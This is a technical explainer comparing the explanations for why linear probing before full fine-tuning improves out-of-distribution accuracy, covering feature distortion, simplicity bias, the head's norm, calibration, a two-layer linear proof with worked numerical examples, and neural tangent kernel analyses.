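# Why linear probing before full fine-tuning improves robustness: the competing explanations and their tests

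## What linear probing before fine-tuning does, and the result to be explained

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) is a two-step method for adapting a neural network to a new task after it has been trained on a large general dataset. The practitioner first trains only the last layer, then trains all the layers together. In 2022, a group at Stanford University reported that networks adapted this way were much more accurate on data unlike their training data than networks whose layers were all trained together from the start. Researchers have since proposed at least four overlapping explanations, some of which concern different parts of the process.

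The earlier round of learning is called pretraining. It often uses data without human labels, and it helps because labelled examples of any one task tend to be scarce. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), the group behind the LP-FT result, give a typical case in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reaches 94% accuracy on it when trained from scratch and 98% when it starts from weights pretrained on unlabelled photographs.

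### Three ways to train the same model

A pretrained classifier has two parts. The feature extractor consists of every layer below the last one, and it turns an input $x$, say a photograph, into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the feature vector. The head is the last layer. It multiplies the feature vector by a weight matrix $V$ and adds a bias vector $b$, which yields one score, or logit, for each class:

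$$f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is 0.41 if the class with logit 2 is correct and 2.41 if the class with logit 0 is correct. Gradient descent reduces the average loss by changing the weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets their size.

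Linear probing (LP) freezes the pretrained feature extractor and trains only the head. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to fixed features, so it takes little compute. Full fine-tuning (FT) adds a randomly initialized head to the pretrained feature extractor and trains both together. LP-FT runs LP first, then trains the whole model starting from the head that LP produced.

FT and the second stage of LP-FT thus train the same weights with the same loss on the same examples, but the head starts with different values. LP-FT also typically uses a smaller learning rate in practice, according to *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024). The head is a very small part of the network. In an example from *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (Chollet, 2020), a guide for users of the Keras software library, the head that tells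 cats from dogs has 2,049 parameters and the pretrained network beneath it has about 20.9 million. The puzzle is how the starting values of so few parameters can affect the whole network's behavior on unfamiliar data.

### The 2022 result

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In this literature, robustness mostly means accuracy on OOD data. Kumar and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy on ten distribution shifts, each of which pairs a training source with a different test source. In FMoW, models sort satellite images into 62 categories such as "hospital"; the training images show North America, and the OOD images show Africa and Europe. Living-17 has 17 categories of animal. Its training images of bears include black bears and sloth bears, while its OOD images show brown bears and polar bears.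 In DomainNet, the training images are sketches, and the OOD images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object.

The pretrained models included MoCo-v2, trained on unlabelled photographs, and CLIP, trained on images paired with text. Both provide good features for these tasks, which is one of the two conditions under which the group claims FT can do worse than LP on OOD data. The other is that the shift is large.

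For most datasets, the group tried six learning rates each for FT and LP-FT, chose among them by accuracy on held-out ID data, and averaged three runs. They used OOD data only for evaluation. For ImageNet, the largest dataset, they gave each stage of LP-FT half as many passes through the data as FT, so the two methods used the same amount of computation. Therefore, neither extra computation nor tuning on the OOD test data can explain the average results below.

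| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| FT | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

FT beat LP by about two points on ID data but lost to it by about seven on OOD data. LP-FT beat FT by 0.6 points ID and 9.6 points OOD, which the paper rounds to 1 and 10. The OOD gain varies widely between shifts. It is about 25 points on DomainNet but about one point on CIFAR-10.1, a test set built by nearly the same procedure as CIFAR-10. FT also comfortably beats plain LP on CIFAR-10.1.

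LP-FT was in use before 2022, and Kumar and colleagues cite examples from 2016 onwards. In his guide (2020, revised 2023), Chollet tells users to unfreeze the pretrained layers only after the new layers have trained to convergence, because otherwise the randomly initialized layers cause very large updates that "will destroy your pre-trained features". In slides on the Stanford work, Liang, Ma and colleagues describe the earlier practice as a heuristic for ID accuracy and mention ULMFiT, a 2018 recipe for fine-tuning language models. The group says nobody had used LP-FT for robustness before. The technique is still in use, for example in *FACT* (2026), a three-phase fine-tuning framework that begins with linear probing.

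### From the starting head to the features, and from the features to accuracy

The starting head can affect final OOD accuracy by changing how the feature extractor adapts during fine-tuning. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) ask how the head influences the features during fine-tuning and how the features' adaptation influences performance afterwards.

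Evidence for one link is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. If an experimenter finds a starting head that halves the distance the features travel, that result supports the link from head to features. The smaller movement could raise OOD accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the experimenter would also have to measure accuracy.

Feature change here means how far the feature vectors move during fine-tuning, regardless of the effect on accuracy. The simplest measure is the distance between an example's feature vector before and after fine-tuning. Another is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes two sets of feature vectors for the same examples and scores how closely the pattern of similarities among the examples matches. If the two sets differ only by a rotation or a uniform scaling, CKA gives the maximum score of 1. Changes in the pattern of similarities lower the score.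 Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, consider CKA better suited than plain distance to measuring what fine-tuning does to pretrained features.

Some feature change can help on OOD data. In the 2022 averages, LP, which leaves the features unchanged, beats FT by 6.9 points OOD, and LP-FT, which changes them, beats LP by another 2.7. Ren and colleagues argue that the right amount of change depends on how well the pretrained features suit the task. In their account, near-optimal features need hardly any, reasonably good ones benefit from mild adaptation, and features far from what the task requires need a lot. In the extreme case, the task depends on a feature that pretraining never supplied, and Boursier and Flammarion (2026) find in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU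 Networks* that LP-FT then leaves some error.

### Four explanations

Kumar and colleagues attribute their result to feature distortion, meaning uneven feature change. While a random head is learning, the features shift in the directions that the training data cover and stay the same in the others. The finished head fits the shifted features, so it makes errors on OOD examples, whose features have moved less. A head from LP already fits the pretrained features fairly well, so fine-tuning disturbs them only slightly. The account covers both links, and the group proved a version of it for a simplified linear network.

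A second explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. For image classifiers the easy feature is often a texture or a background, which may no longer predict the label when the data changes. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that FT can settle on such shortcuts. They argue that LP-FT depends heavily on the quality of the LP solution because it stays close to it. They think this explanation complements feature distortion and that adaptation should limit both problems. Because ordinary LP-FT remains susceptible to simplicity bias, they also modify the LP step.

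Simplicity bias is about which features the classifier uses, so it mainly concerns how features affect accuracy. Two networks whose features have changed by the same distance could differ widely in OOD accuracy if one relies on backgrounds and the other on the animal's shape. The distance between feature vectors would not reveal this difference.

Tomihari and Sato emphasise the head norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the head's weight matrix $V$. They find that LP with cross-entropy loss increases this norm considerably. When the norm is large, a small change in the features produces a large change in the logits, so fine-tuning can fit the labels while changing the features less. To explain why smaller feature changes improve OOD accuracy, Tomihari and Sato rely on the feature distortion theory, which they regard their findings as supporting.

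Besides its norm, the starting head affects feature change through the residual, the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities when fine-tuning starts. In the example with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, if the first class is correct, the label is (1, 0, 0) and the residual is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). Ren and colleagues call the average size of the residual "energy" and treat it as the main control on how far the features adapt. LP normally both shrinks the residual and enlarges the norm, so a plain comparison of FT with LP-FT cannot separate their effects.

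The last explanation concerns confidence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. LP-FT can change a model's confidence because a larger head produces larger logits. Doubling the logits in the example from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number after training, can undo such an increase.

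Rescaling a finished model's logits doesn't change the order of the classes, so it cannot make the predictions more accurate. Tomihari and Sato therefore treat overconfidence as a drawback of the large head, to be corrected after fine-tuning. If confidence contributes to robustness, it probably has to do so during fine-tuning. A starting head that is confident and mostly correct leaves a small residual, so calibration, like the head's norm, would influence how fine-tuning changes the features.

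## Theory in a two-layer linear network: how a random head distorts features

The feature-distortion explanation rests on a proof about a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse by hand. Kumar and colleagues replaced the deep feature extractor with a single matrix and studied where training ends up when it starts from good features and an arbitrary head. Many different settings of the weights bring the training loss to zero but give different predictions on other data. The starting point determines which of these settings training reaches, so the proof has to track how the weights change during training.

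### The model

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The feature extractor is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, so the features are $Bx$. There is only one output, so the head is a list $v$ of $k$ numbers, and the model has no bias term:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

This two-layer network computes the same function as an ordinary linear model with weights $w = B^\top v$. Both models can express the same functions, but training changes $w$ differently when it is split into two layers.

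The task is regression with noiseless labels $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, where $B_\star$ holds the true features and $v_\star$ is the true head. The true weights are $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. Both $B_\star$ and the pretrained matrix $B_0$ have orthonormal rows. The pretrained features' error, $\epsilon$, is the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best rotation, since a head can undo any rotation of its features. Pretrained features are called "good" when $\epsilon$ is small.

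The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, and they span an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$. Kumar and colleagues assume that $m$ is smaller than $d-k$ and suggest $d = 10{,}000$ input dimensions, $k = 100$ features and $m = 5{,}000$ training dimensions as typical values. The training data then covers only half of the dimensions of the input space. OOD inputs can point in any direction, including those outside $S$, which is how the model represents a large distribution shift.

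Training minimises the squared loss $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$ by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so any damage in this model occurs even at the smallest learning rate. LP updates only the head $v$, while FT starts $v$ at zero or at random values and updates it together with $B$.

### Why the features move unevenly

Let $r = Y - XB^\top v$ be the residuals, one for each training example. The entry of $B$ in row $i$ and column $j$ contributes $v_i x_j$ times its own value to the output. For one example with residual $r_n$, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to that entry is therefore $-2r_n v_i x_j$. Summing over the examples gives

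$$\frac{\partial \hat L}{\partial B} = -2\,v\,r^\top X$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$. Multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives $-2\,v\,r^\top Xu = 0$, so $Bu$ stays at its initial value $B_0u$ throughout training, whatever the head and the residuals are. In directions that the training data cover, the gradient is generally not zero and the features change, and this uneven change across directions is called feature distortion.

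The head $v$, by contrast, multiplies the features of every input, so changing it affects predictions in all directions. Training adjusts $v$ until it gives the right answers on the features that moved. Inputs in uncovered directions still have their pretrained features, which the adjusted head does not fit.

Gradient flow also keeps the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ constant, because the gradients of the two layers change both terms by the same amount. If the head has to change a great deal, the features must therefore change too.

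### An example with two inputs and one feature

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a drawing of two-dimensional inputs and one feature, but a numerical example is easier to check. Suppose the pretrained features are perfect, $B_0 = B_\star = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the true head is 1. All the training data lie on the first axis, and the input (1, 0) with label 0.6 is enough to represent them. A model with head $v$ and features $(b_1,\ b_2)$ predicts $v\,b_1$ for this input and $v\,b_2$ for the unseen input (0, 1), whose correct value is 0.8.

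With the residual $r = 0.6 - v b_1$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2r\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2r\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

Both $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ change at the rate $4r\,v\,b_1$, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant. Training ends when $v b_1 = 0.6$. These two conditions fix the end point. For a head that starts at 0, the constant is $-0.36$. Substituting $b_1 = 0.6/v$ gives $v^4 + 0.36v^2 - 0.36 = 0$, so $v^2 = 0.446$ and $v = 0.668$. Then $b_1 = 0.898$, and the product is 0.600 as required. The same calculation for other starting heads gives these results:

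| Starting head | Final head $v$ | Final $b_1$ (starts at 0.6) | Prediction for (0, 1), correct value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.930 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.933 | 0.310 | 1.546 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Every row fits the training data exactly. When the head starts at 0, the feature on the first axis grows to 0.898, so a head of 0.668 produces 0.6. The feature on the second axis is still 0.8 and needs a head of 1. A head that starts at 1, where LP would put it, leaves no residual, so training does not change it.

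A large initial head does not by itself prevent feature distortion. The head that starts at 2 initially predicts 1.2 instead of 0.6, and training corrects this mostly by shrinking the feature. The head stays close to 2, so its prediction on the second axis is almost twice the correct answer.

Even in a model this simple, how far the feature moves does not determine the OOD error. This head and the one that starts at 0 have initial residuals of the same size, 0.6, and they move the feature by nearly the same distance, 0.290 and 0.298. Yet the OOD error is 0.75 in one case and 0.27 in the other.

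### The lower bound on the error of fine-tuning

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the argument to any number of inputs and features. At every time $t$ during FT,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\alpha,\ \alpha^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The left side is the root mean squared error on OOD data. On the right, $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over OOD inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures how strongly OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If they all lay in the training subspace, it would be zero and the bound would be trivial.

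The factor $c$ measures how much the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data. It is the shortest length that a unit vector in the row space of $B_0$ can have after projection onto those directions. The theorem requires $c$ to be positive, and in the two-input example it is 0.8.

The head enters through $\alpha$, which the paper writes as $\varphi$:

$$\alpha^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|$$

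This is the alignment error of the starting head $v_0$. It is zero if the head starts at $v_\star$. If the head is drawn from a normal distribution, the error is almost never close to zero, whatever the variance.

The proof supposes that the OOD error is tiny and derives a contradiction. In the uncovered directions the features are still the pretrained ones, which are nearly correct, so the head could only predict well there if it were close to $v_\star$. A small error overall would also require $B^\top v$ to be close to $w_\star$. With the head near $v_\star$, this means that $B^\top v_\star$ must still be close to its starting value $B_0^\top v_\star$. Multiplying the constant matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

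$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B_0^\top v_\star\rVert^2 = (v^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B^\top v_\star\rVert^2$$

The two terms with $B$ are nearly equal, so the two terms with the head must be as well. Then $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2$ would have to be close to $(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$, which is false for a head with a large alignment error.

Early stopping does not help because each of these steps holds throughout training. The features in uncovered directions stay frozen and the matrix stays constant the whole time. In the example, the head that starts at 0 climbs towards 0.668 and the head that starts at 2 falls towards 1.933, and neither passes through 1 at any point.

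The same example illustrates how tight the bound is. It has $m = d-k$, slightly outside the stated assumptions, but the proof only needs $k \le d-m$. If OOD inputs vary equally in both directions, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.20 for the head that starts at 0, and the actual error is 0.27. For the head that starts at 2, the bound is 0.35 and the actual error is 0.75. For the head that starts at −1, the bound is zero, although the actual error is 1.6, the largest in the table. This happens because $\alpha^2$ ignores sign, so it is the same for a head that points in exactly the wrong direction as for a perfectly aligned one.

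With many features the guarantee becomes weak. For the suggested sizes of 10,000, 5,000 and 100 and a randomly oriented training subspace, the paper's estimate of $c$ is about 0.6, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the true weights have length one and the head starts at zero, the bound is roughly $0.6/10 \times 1/4 = 0.015$, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A feature error $\epsilon$ above 0.015 would make the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The proof also drops constant factors, so the inequality holds only up to a constant. The theorem shows that FT cannot avoid some OOD error when the pretrained features are very good, but it does not predict the size of that error and cannot by itself explain a loss of seven accuracy points.

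The root error of LP on OOD data is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, so it goes to zero as the features approach perfection, while the error of FT does not. The ratio of LP's error to FT's therefore also goes to zero, even if FT is stopped at the best point in training. This result requires a few further conditions, chiefly that the training data cover all $m$ dimensions of $S$ and are not orthogonal to any of the features.

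On ID data, FT instead does better than linear probing. If the features are imperfect and the data cover more directions than there are features, no head on the frozen features can fit all the labels, but FT can fit them by adjusting the features.

### What the model proves about LP-FT

The result for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features. In that case, LP recovers the true head exactly, up to the rotation that separates $B_0$ from $B_\star$. The residuals are then zero, so both gradients are zero and the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing. The OOD error stays at zero, whereas FT from a random head has a positive OOD error at all times. Kumar and colleagues call the result "just a first cut result", since LP alone achieves zero OOD error under the same assumption.

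The proof therefore explains why a probed head avoids the damage done by a random one. It doesn't explain why LP-FT should beat LP, because the two methods give the same model in the case it covers. For imperfect features, the group proved a lower bound on the error of FT but found no upper bound for LP-FT. Apart from special cases, no formula exists for the path the weights take during training.

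One such special case adds a third input to the example, with training data that cover the first two axes equally. The pretrained feature is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which omits the second input, and the true weights are (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The best head on the frozen feature is 0.8, which leaves training error for fine-tuning to reduce. Because there is a single feature, the end point again follows from the constant difference between $v^2$ and the squared length of the feature. The last column of the table changes only the true weight on the unseen third axis, from 0.8 to 0.64.

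| Method | Fits training data | Prediction for (0, 0, 1) | Error if the truth is 0.8 | Error if the truth is 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | no | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0 |
| FT from a head of 0 | yes | 0.535 | 0.265 | 0.105 |
| LP-FT | yes | 0.696 | 0.104 | 0.056 |

If the truth is 0.8, LP-FT does best on OOD data, followed by LP and then FT, which matches the average results of the 2022 experiments. Fitting the training data moves the head from 0.8 to 0.870, which happens to be closer to the true value of 1. If the truth is 0.64, LP is best. The training data are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which case holds. Any general proof that LP-FT beats LP on OOD data would need an assumption about how the pretrained features are wrong.

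The example also shows why $\epsilon$ has a minus sign in Theorem 3.3, even though worse features should increase the error. If the true weight were 0.535, FT from zero would be exactly right, because the error in the features and the distortion from fine-tuning would cancel. Kumar and colleagues consider such a cancellation very unlikely, but their proof cannot rule it out.

### Which conclusions survive when the assumptions change

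The assumption of good features matters most. FT loses to LP in this model because the features start out nearly right in directions absent from the training data, and fine-tuning from a wrong head leaves the head and those features mismatched. If the pretrained features were poor in those directions, preserving them would help little, so Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to good features. The model also cannot add features in those directions. For a nonlinear two-layer network, Boursier and Flammarion prove that fine-tuning can learn one feature missing from pretraining while keeping the pretrained ones, if the head trains infinitely faster than the hidden weights.

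*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives the exact generalization error in diagonal linear networks, a simpler relative of this model in which each input has its own chain of weights. The initial weights put the network into one of four regimes, which differ in how well it can reuse old features and learn new ones. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow it to do both, which helps on tasks that need only some of the pretrained features. How fine-tuning changes features therefore depends on the relative scale of the layers as well as the head's direction.

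The gradient argument also holds when cross-entropy replaces the squared loss. Ren and colleagues show in their derivation that the loss affects the gradient only through the residual. This is the label minus the output for squared loss, and the label minus the predicted probabilities for cross-entropy. The factor $X$ remains, so the features still don't move in uncovered directions, and $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant.

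With cross-entropy, LP-FT has no resting point like the one in the proof, because softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1 and so the residual never reaches zero. Suppose the two-input model has to classify inputs by the sign of the true output, again with training data only on the first axis. It can always lower its loss by increasing $v b_1$, so $v$ and $b_1$ both grow without limit while $b_2$ stays at 0.8. The second input then counts for less and less compared with the first. This happens from any positive starting head, including a probed one. If the head already fits the training data confidently, the small residuals slow this drift but don't stop it. LP-FT's protection therefore depends on training for a limited time.

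The sharp division between features that move and features that stay fixed comes from linearity. In a deep network, the same weights process every input, so adjusting a filter on sketches also changes the features of photographs. OOD features do move in real networks, though usually less than ID features. A weaker version of the argument could still hold if features move less for inputs that are less like the training data. Tomihari and Sato derive the same lemma through a kernel analysis. Kumar and colleagues also suggest this approach but leave the extension to future work. They reason that a network is almost linear in its weights near its starting point and has far more weights than there are training examples, so the training data should leave many directions uncovered.

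The last assumption is that LP brings the residual to zero, which Ren and colleagues object rarely happens in practice. Even a probe that classifies every training example correctly leaves some gap between its probabilities and the labels, and many probes are far less accurate. In one set of tests, Ren and colleagues combined three pretrained image networks with three downstream datasets, and the probed head's training accuracy was below 80% in six of the nine combinations. It was 96% for a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and probed on STL10, a ten-class photograph dataset, but only 7% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 and probed on 102 kinds of flower. Kumar and colleagues did not start fine-tuning from zero residuals in their LP-FT experiments either, because they trained their probes with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

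The objection limits the result for LP-FT, where the features stay fixed only because the residual is exactly zero. It does not affect Theorem 3.3, which concerns heads that start far from the true one. A head that starts only slightly wrong may do little damage. In the two-input example, starting the head at 0.9 instead of 1 gives a final prediction of 0.744, much closer to 0.8 than the 0.535 that results from starting at 0. Ren and colleagues also analyse a two-layer linear model without assuming optimal features, and they prove that longer probing steadily reduces the distance between the original and final features.

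They also see the remaining residual as useful because it lets fine-tuning adapt features that do not yet suit the task perfectly. By that reasoning, any advantage of LP-FT over LP must come from the residual that the proof sets to zero.

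## Theory from the neural tangent kernel: the residual and the norm of the head

The two-layer proof works because its feature extractor is linear. For a Transformer, nobody can follow the weights exactly through training. A common approximation treats the network as linear in its weights near their values at the start of fine-tuning. The derivatives at those values then determine how a training step changes the network's output on every input. Using this approximation, Ren and colleagues connected feature change to the residual, and Tomihari and Sato connected it to the norm of the head.

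### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights. The residual of training example $i$ is $\delta_i = e_{y_i} - p(x_i)$, where $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. One gradient descent step on the cross-entropy loss, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\delta_i$$

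To first order, the logits of any input $x$ change by $\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\Delta\theta$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set. This gives

$$f_1(x) - f_0(x) \approx \eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\delta_i, \qquad \Theta(x,x_i) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

The matrix $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It has one row and one column per class, and its entries measure how strongly each class's residual on $x_i$ shifts each logit on $x$. The entries are large when the same weights affect the logits on both inputs, so correcting one example also changes the output on the other.

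Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. The first-order formula then describes all of training. Real networks have finite width, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so researchers use the empirical NTK, which they compute from the network's actual weights when fine-tuning begins. Its predictions stay accurate only while the kernel changes little, a condition known as the NTK regime.

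### Feature change as kernel, direction and residual

Ren and colleagues apply the same first-order step to the feature vector. For a linear head and $N$ training examples, their update is

$$\phi_{t+1}(x) - \phi_t(x) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \underbrace{\Theta^\phi_t(x,x_i)}_{\text{kernel}}\ \underbrace{V_t^\top}_{\text{direction}}\ \underbrace{\delta_{i,t}}_{\text{residual}} + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\Theta^\phi$ is the NTK of the feature extractor alone, and $V^\top$ maps the residual $\delta$ from class space to a direction in feature space. The head vector of class $k$, written $v_k$, is the $k$-th row of $V$. With the residual $\delta = (0.33, -0.24, -0.09)$ from the three-class example, $V^\top\delta$ equals $0.33v_1 - 0.24v_2 - 0.09v_3$. The step moves the features towards the head vector of the correct class and away from the other two. Through the kernel, the step also moves the features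 of other inputs.

The head thus sets both the residual and the direction. A random head pushes the features in random directions, which change as the head learns. Ren and colleagues found that the direction term changed a great deal early in fine-tuning when they skipped probing, but changed little when they first trained the head for 1,024 passes through the training data.

Their Proposition 1 bounds the total movement after $T$ steps:

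$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert\phi_T(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert \;\le\; c\cdot\mathbb{E}_i\lVert\delta_{i,0}\rVert, \qquad c = \eta\, C_1 C_2\, T$$

Ren and colleagues call the average on the right the average initial energy. To derive the bound, they add up the updates over all steps and replace the norm of each product with the product of the norms. $C_1$ is an upper limit on the size of the kernel, and $C_2$ on the norm of the head. They also assume that the kernel stays constant and that the residuals shrink during training, so the initial residual can replace every later one. They acknowledge that the bound is loose.

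With three classes and equal probabilities, the residual has length 0.82. If the probe gives the correct class a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly, the length is 0.06, about 13 times smaller. For a fixed $c$, the bound on feature change falls by the same factor.

But LP also changes $c$, because it usually increases the head's norm. On CB, a three-class dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Tomihari and Sato measured a head norm of 0.95 before LP and 24.8 after it. If the norm grew 26-fold alongside the 13-fold drop in the residual, the bound would double. Proposition 1 therefore shows that a smaller residual lowers the limit on feature change when the head norm, learning rate and training length are the same, but not that LP-FT moves the features less than FT.

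### How probing length changes distance, norm and direction

Features can move by growing longer, by turning, or both. Growing longer mostly spreads the existing pattern out, while turning can rearrange it. Ren and colleagues separate these effects in their Proposition 2, which covers a two-layer linear network with squared loss. They assume the NTK regime and train until the loss is zero, which gives a formula for the final weights:

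$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + J^\top K^{-1}(Y - q_0)$$

The training labels are $Y$, and the predictions at the start of fine-tuning are $q_0$. The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the weights, and $K = JJ^\top$ is the kernel for the training set.

Suppose $q_0 = sY$, where $s$ is the fraction of the labels that the probe has already fitted. It rises from 0 for a head that predicts zero to 1 for a perfect probe. The squared distance between the old and new features is then proportional to $(1-s)^2$, so it falls steadily as probing continues. The dot product of the old and new features is a constant plus a multiple of $s(1-s)$. It is largest when the probe has fitted half of each label. The squared norm of the new features also rises and then falls, with its peak at a fraction $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2. Going from a perfect probe to no probe at all gives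 three phases:

| Fraction $s$ fitted by the probe | Distance moved | Dot product with old features | Norm of new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 down to 1/2 | grows | grows | grows |
| from 1/2 down to $\beta$ | grows | shrinks | grows |
| from $\beta$ down to 0 | grows | shrinks | shrinks |

In the top row, the features mostly grow longer and turn only slightly. Ren and colleagues consider this desirable in most transfer tasks because it can pull overlapping classes apart without changing the overall arrangement much. In the middle row, the features change direction sharply. Ren and colleagues could not derive the exact curve for the cosine between old and new features, but found that it usually falls as the initial residual grows.

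The proof holds the kernel fixed while $q_0$ varies, although both depend on the starting head, so it leaves out any effect of the head's norm through the kernel. It also does not cover test error. Ren and colleagues state that their analysis offers no theoretical guarantee about performance, and they use experiments to support the claim that suitable feature change improves generalization.

### Separating the head's part of the kernel from the features' part

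Tomihari and Sato put the head norm into the kernel explicitly. The model $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$ has three groups of weights, and each contributes one term to the NTK. The derivative of the logits with respect to $V$ contains the feature vector, so the head's weights contribute the dot product of two feature vectors. The bias contributes 1. For the weights of the feature extractor, the chain rule puts $V$ in front of the derivative of $\phi$, once for $x$ and once for $x_i$. With $V_0$ and $\phi_0$ for the head and features at the start of fine-tuning, this gives

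$$\Theta(x,x_i) = P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i)$$

$$P(x,x_i) = \big(\langle\phi_0(x),\phi_0(x_i)\rangle + 1\big)I, \qquad F(x,x_i) = V_0\,\Theta^\phi(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top$$

$P$ describes learning through the head. It depends only on the pretrained features, so LP leaves it unchanged. Because $P$ is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, a residual for one class changes only that class's logit. $F$ describes learning through the features and is zero if the features are frozen. It contains the head twice because the error passes back through the head to the features, and the changed features pass forward through the head to the logits.

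If a single step stands in for the whole of fine-tuning, the changes in the logits and features are

$$f^{\text{FT}}(x) - f_0(x) = \eta\sum_i\big(P(x,x_i)+F(x,x_i)\big)\delta_i \tag{1}$$

$$\phi^{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i\Theta^\phi(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i \tag{2}$$

Equation (2) is Ren and colleagues' update for the first step, with the factor $1/N$ absorbed into the learning rate. If the head is multiplied by 10 while the residuals stay the same, the feature change in equation (2) grows by a factor of 10, and the part of the logit change that comes from $F$ grows by a factor of 100.

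Tomihari and Sato infer from this difference that a head with a large norm limits how much the features change. They also attribute the smaller feature change in LP-FT to the smaller residuals after LP and to LP-FT's usually smaller learning rate.

### Does a larger head reduce feature change?

Arithmetic supports the inference. A class's logit is $v_k\cdot\phi(x) + b_k$, so moving the features by a distance $d$ can raise the logit by at most $\lVert v_k\rVert d$. Raising the logit by 1 through the features alone therefore requires a movement of at least 1 if $\lVert v_k\rVert = 1$, but a movement of 0.04 can be enough if $\lVert v_k\rVert = 25$.

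In equation (2), a larger head makes the features move further for the same learning rate and residual, which seems to imply the opposite. A model with one training example and one logit shows how both can be true. Let the feature vector have norm 3, so that $P = 3^2 + 1 = 10$, and let the features' own kernel be the identity, so that $F = \lVert v\rVert^2$. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.01 and a residual of 0.5. Its last column is the feature movement divided by the total change in the logit.

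| Head norm | Feature movement | Logit change through the head | Logit change through the features | Feature movement per unit of logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 3.125 | 0.039 |

At equal step size, the features move 25 times as far with a head of norm 25 as with a head of norm 1. The larger head can reduce feature change only if the learning rate is smaller or the model fits the labels earlier, which makes the residual vanish. A large head tends to require a smaller learning rate, because a logit change of more than 3 in one step would often overshoot.

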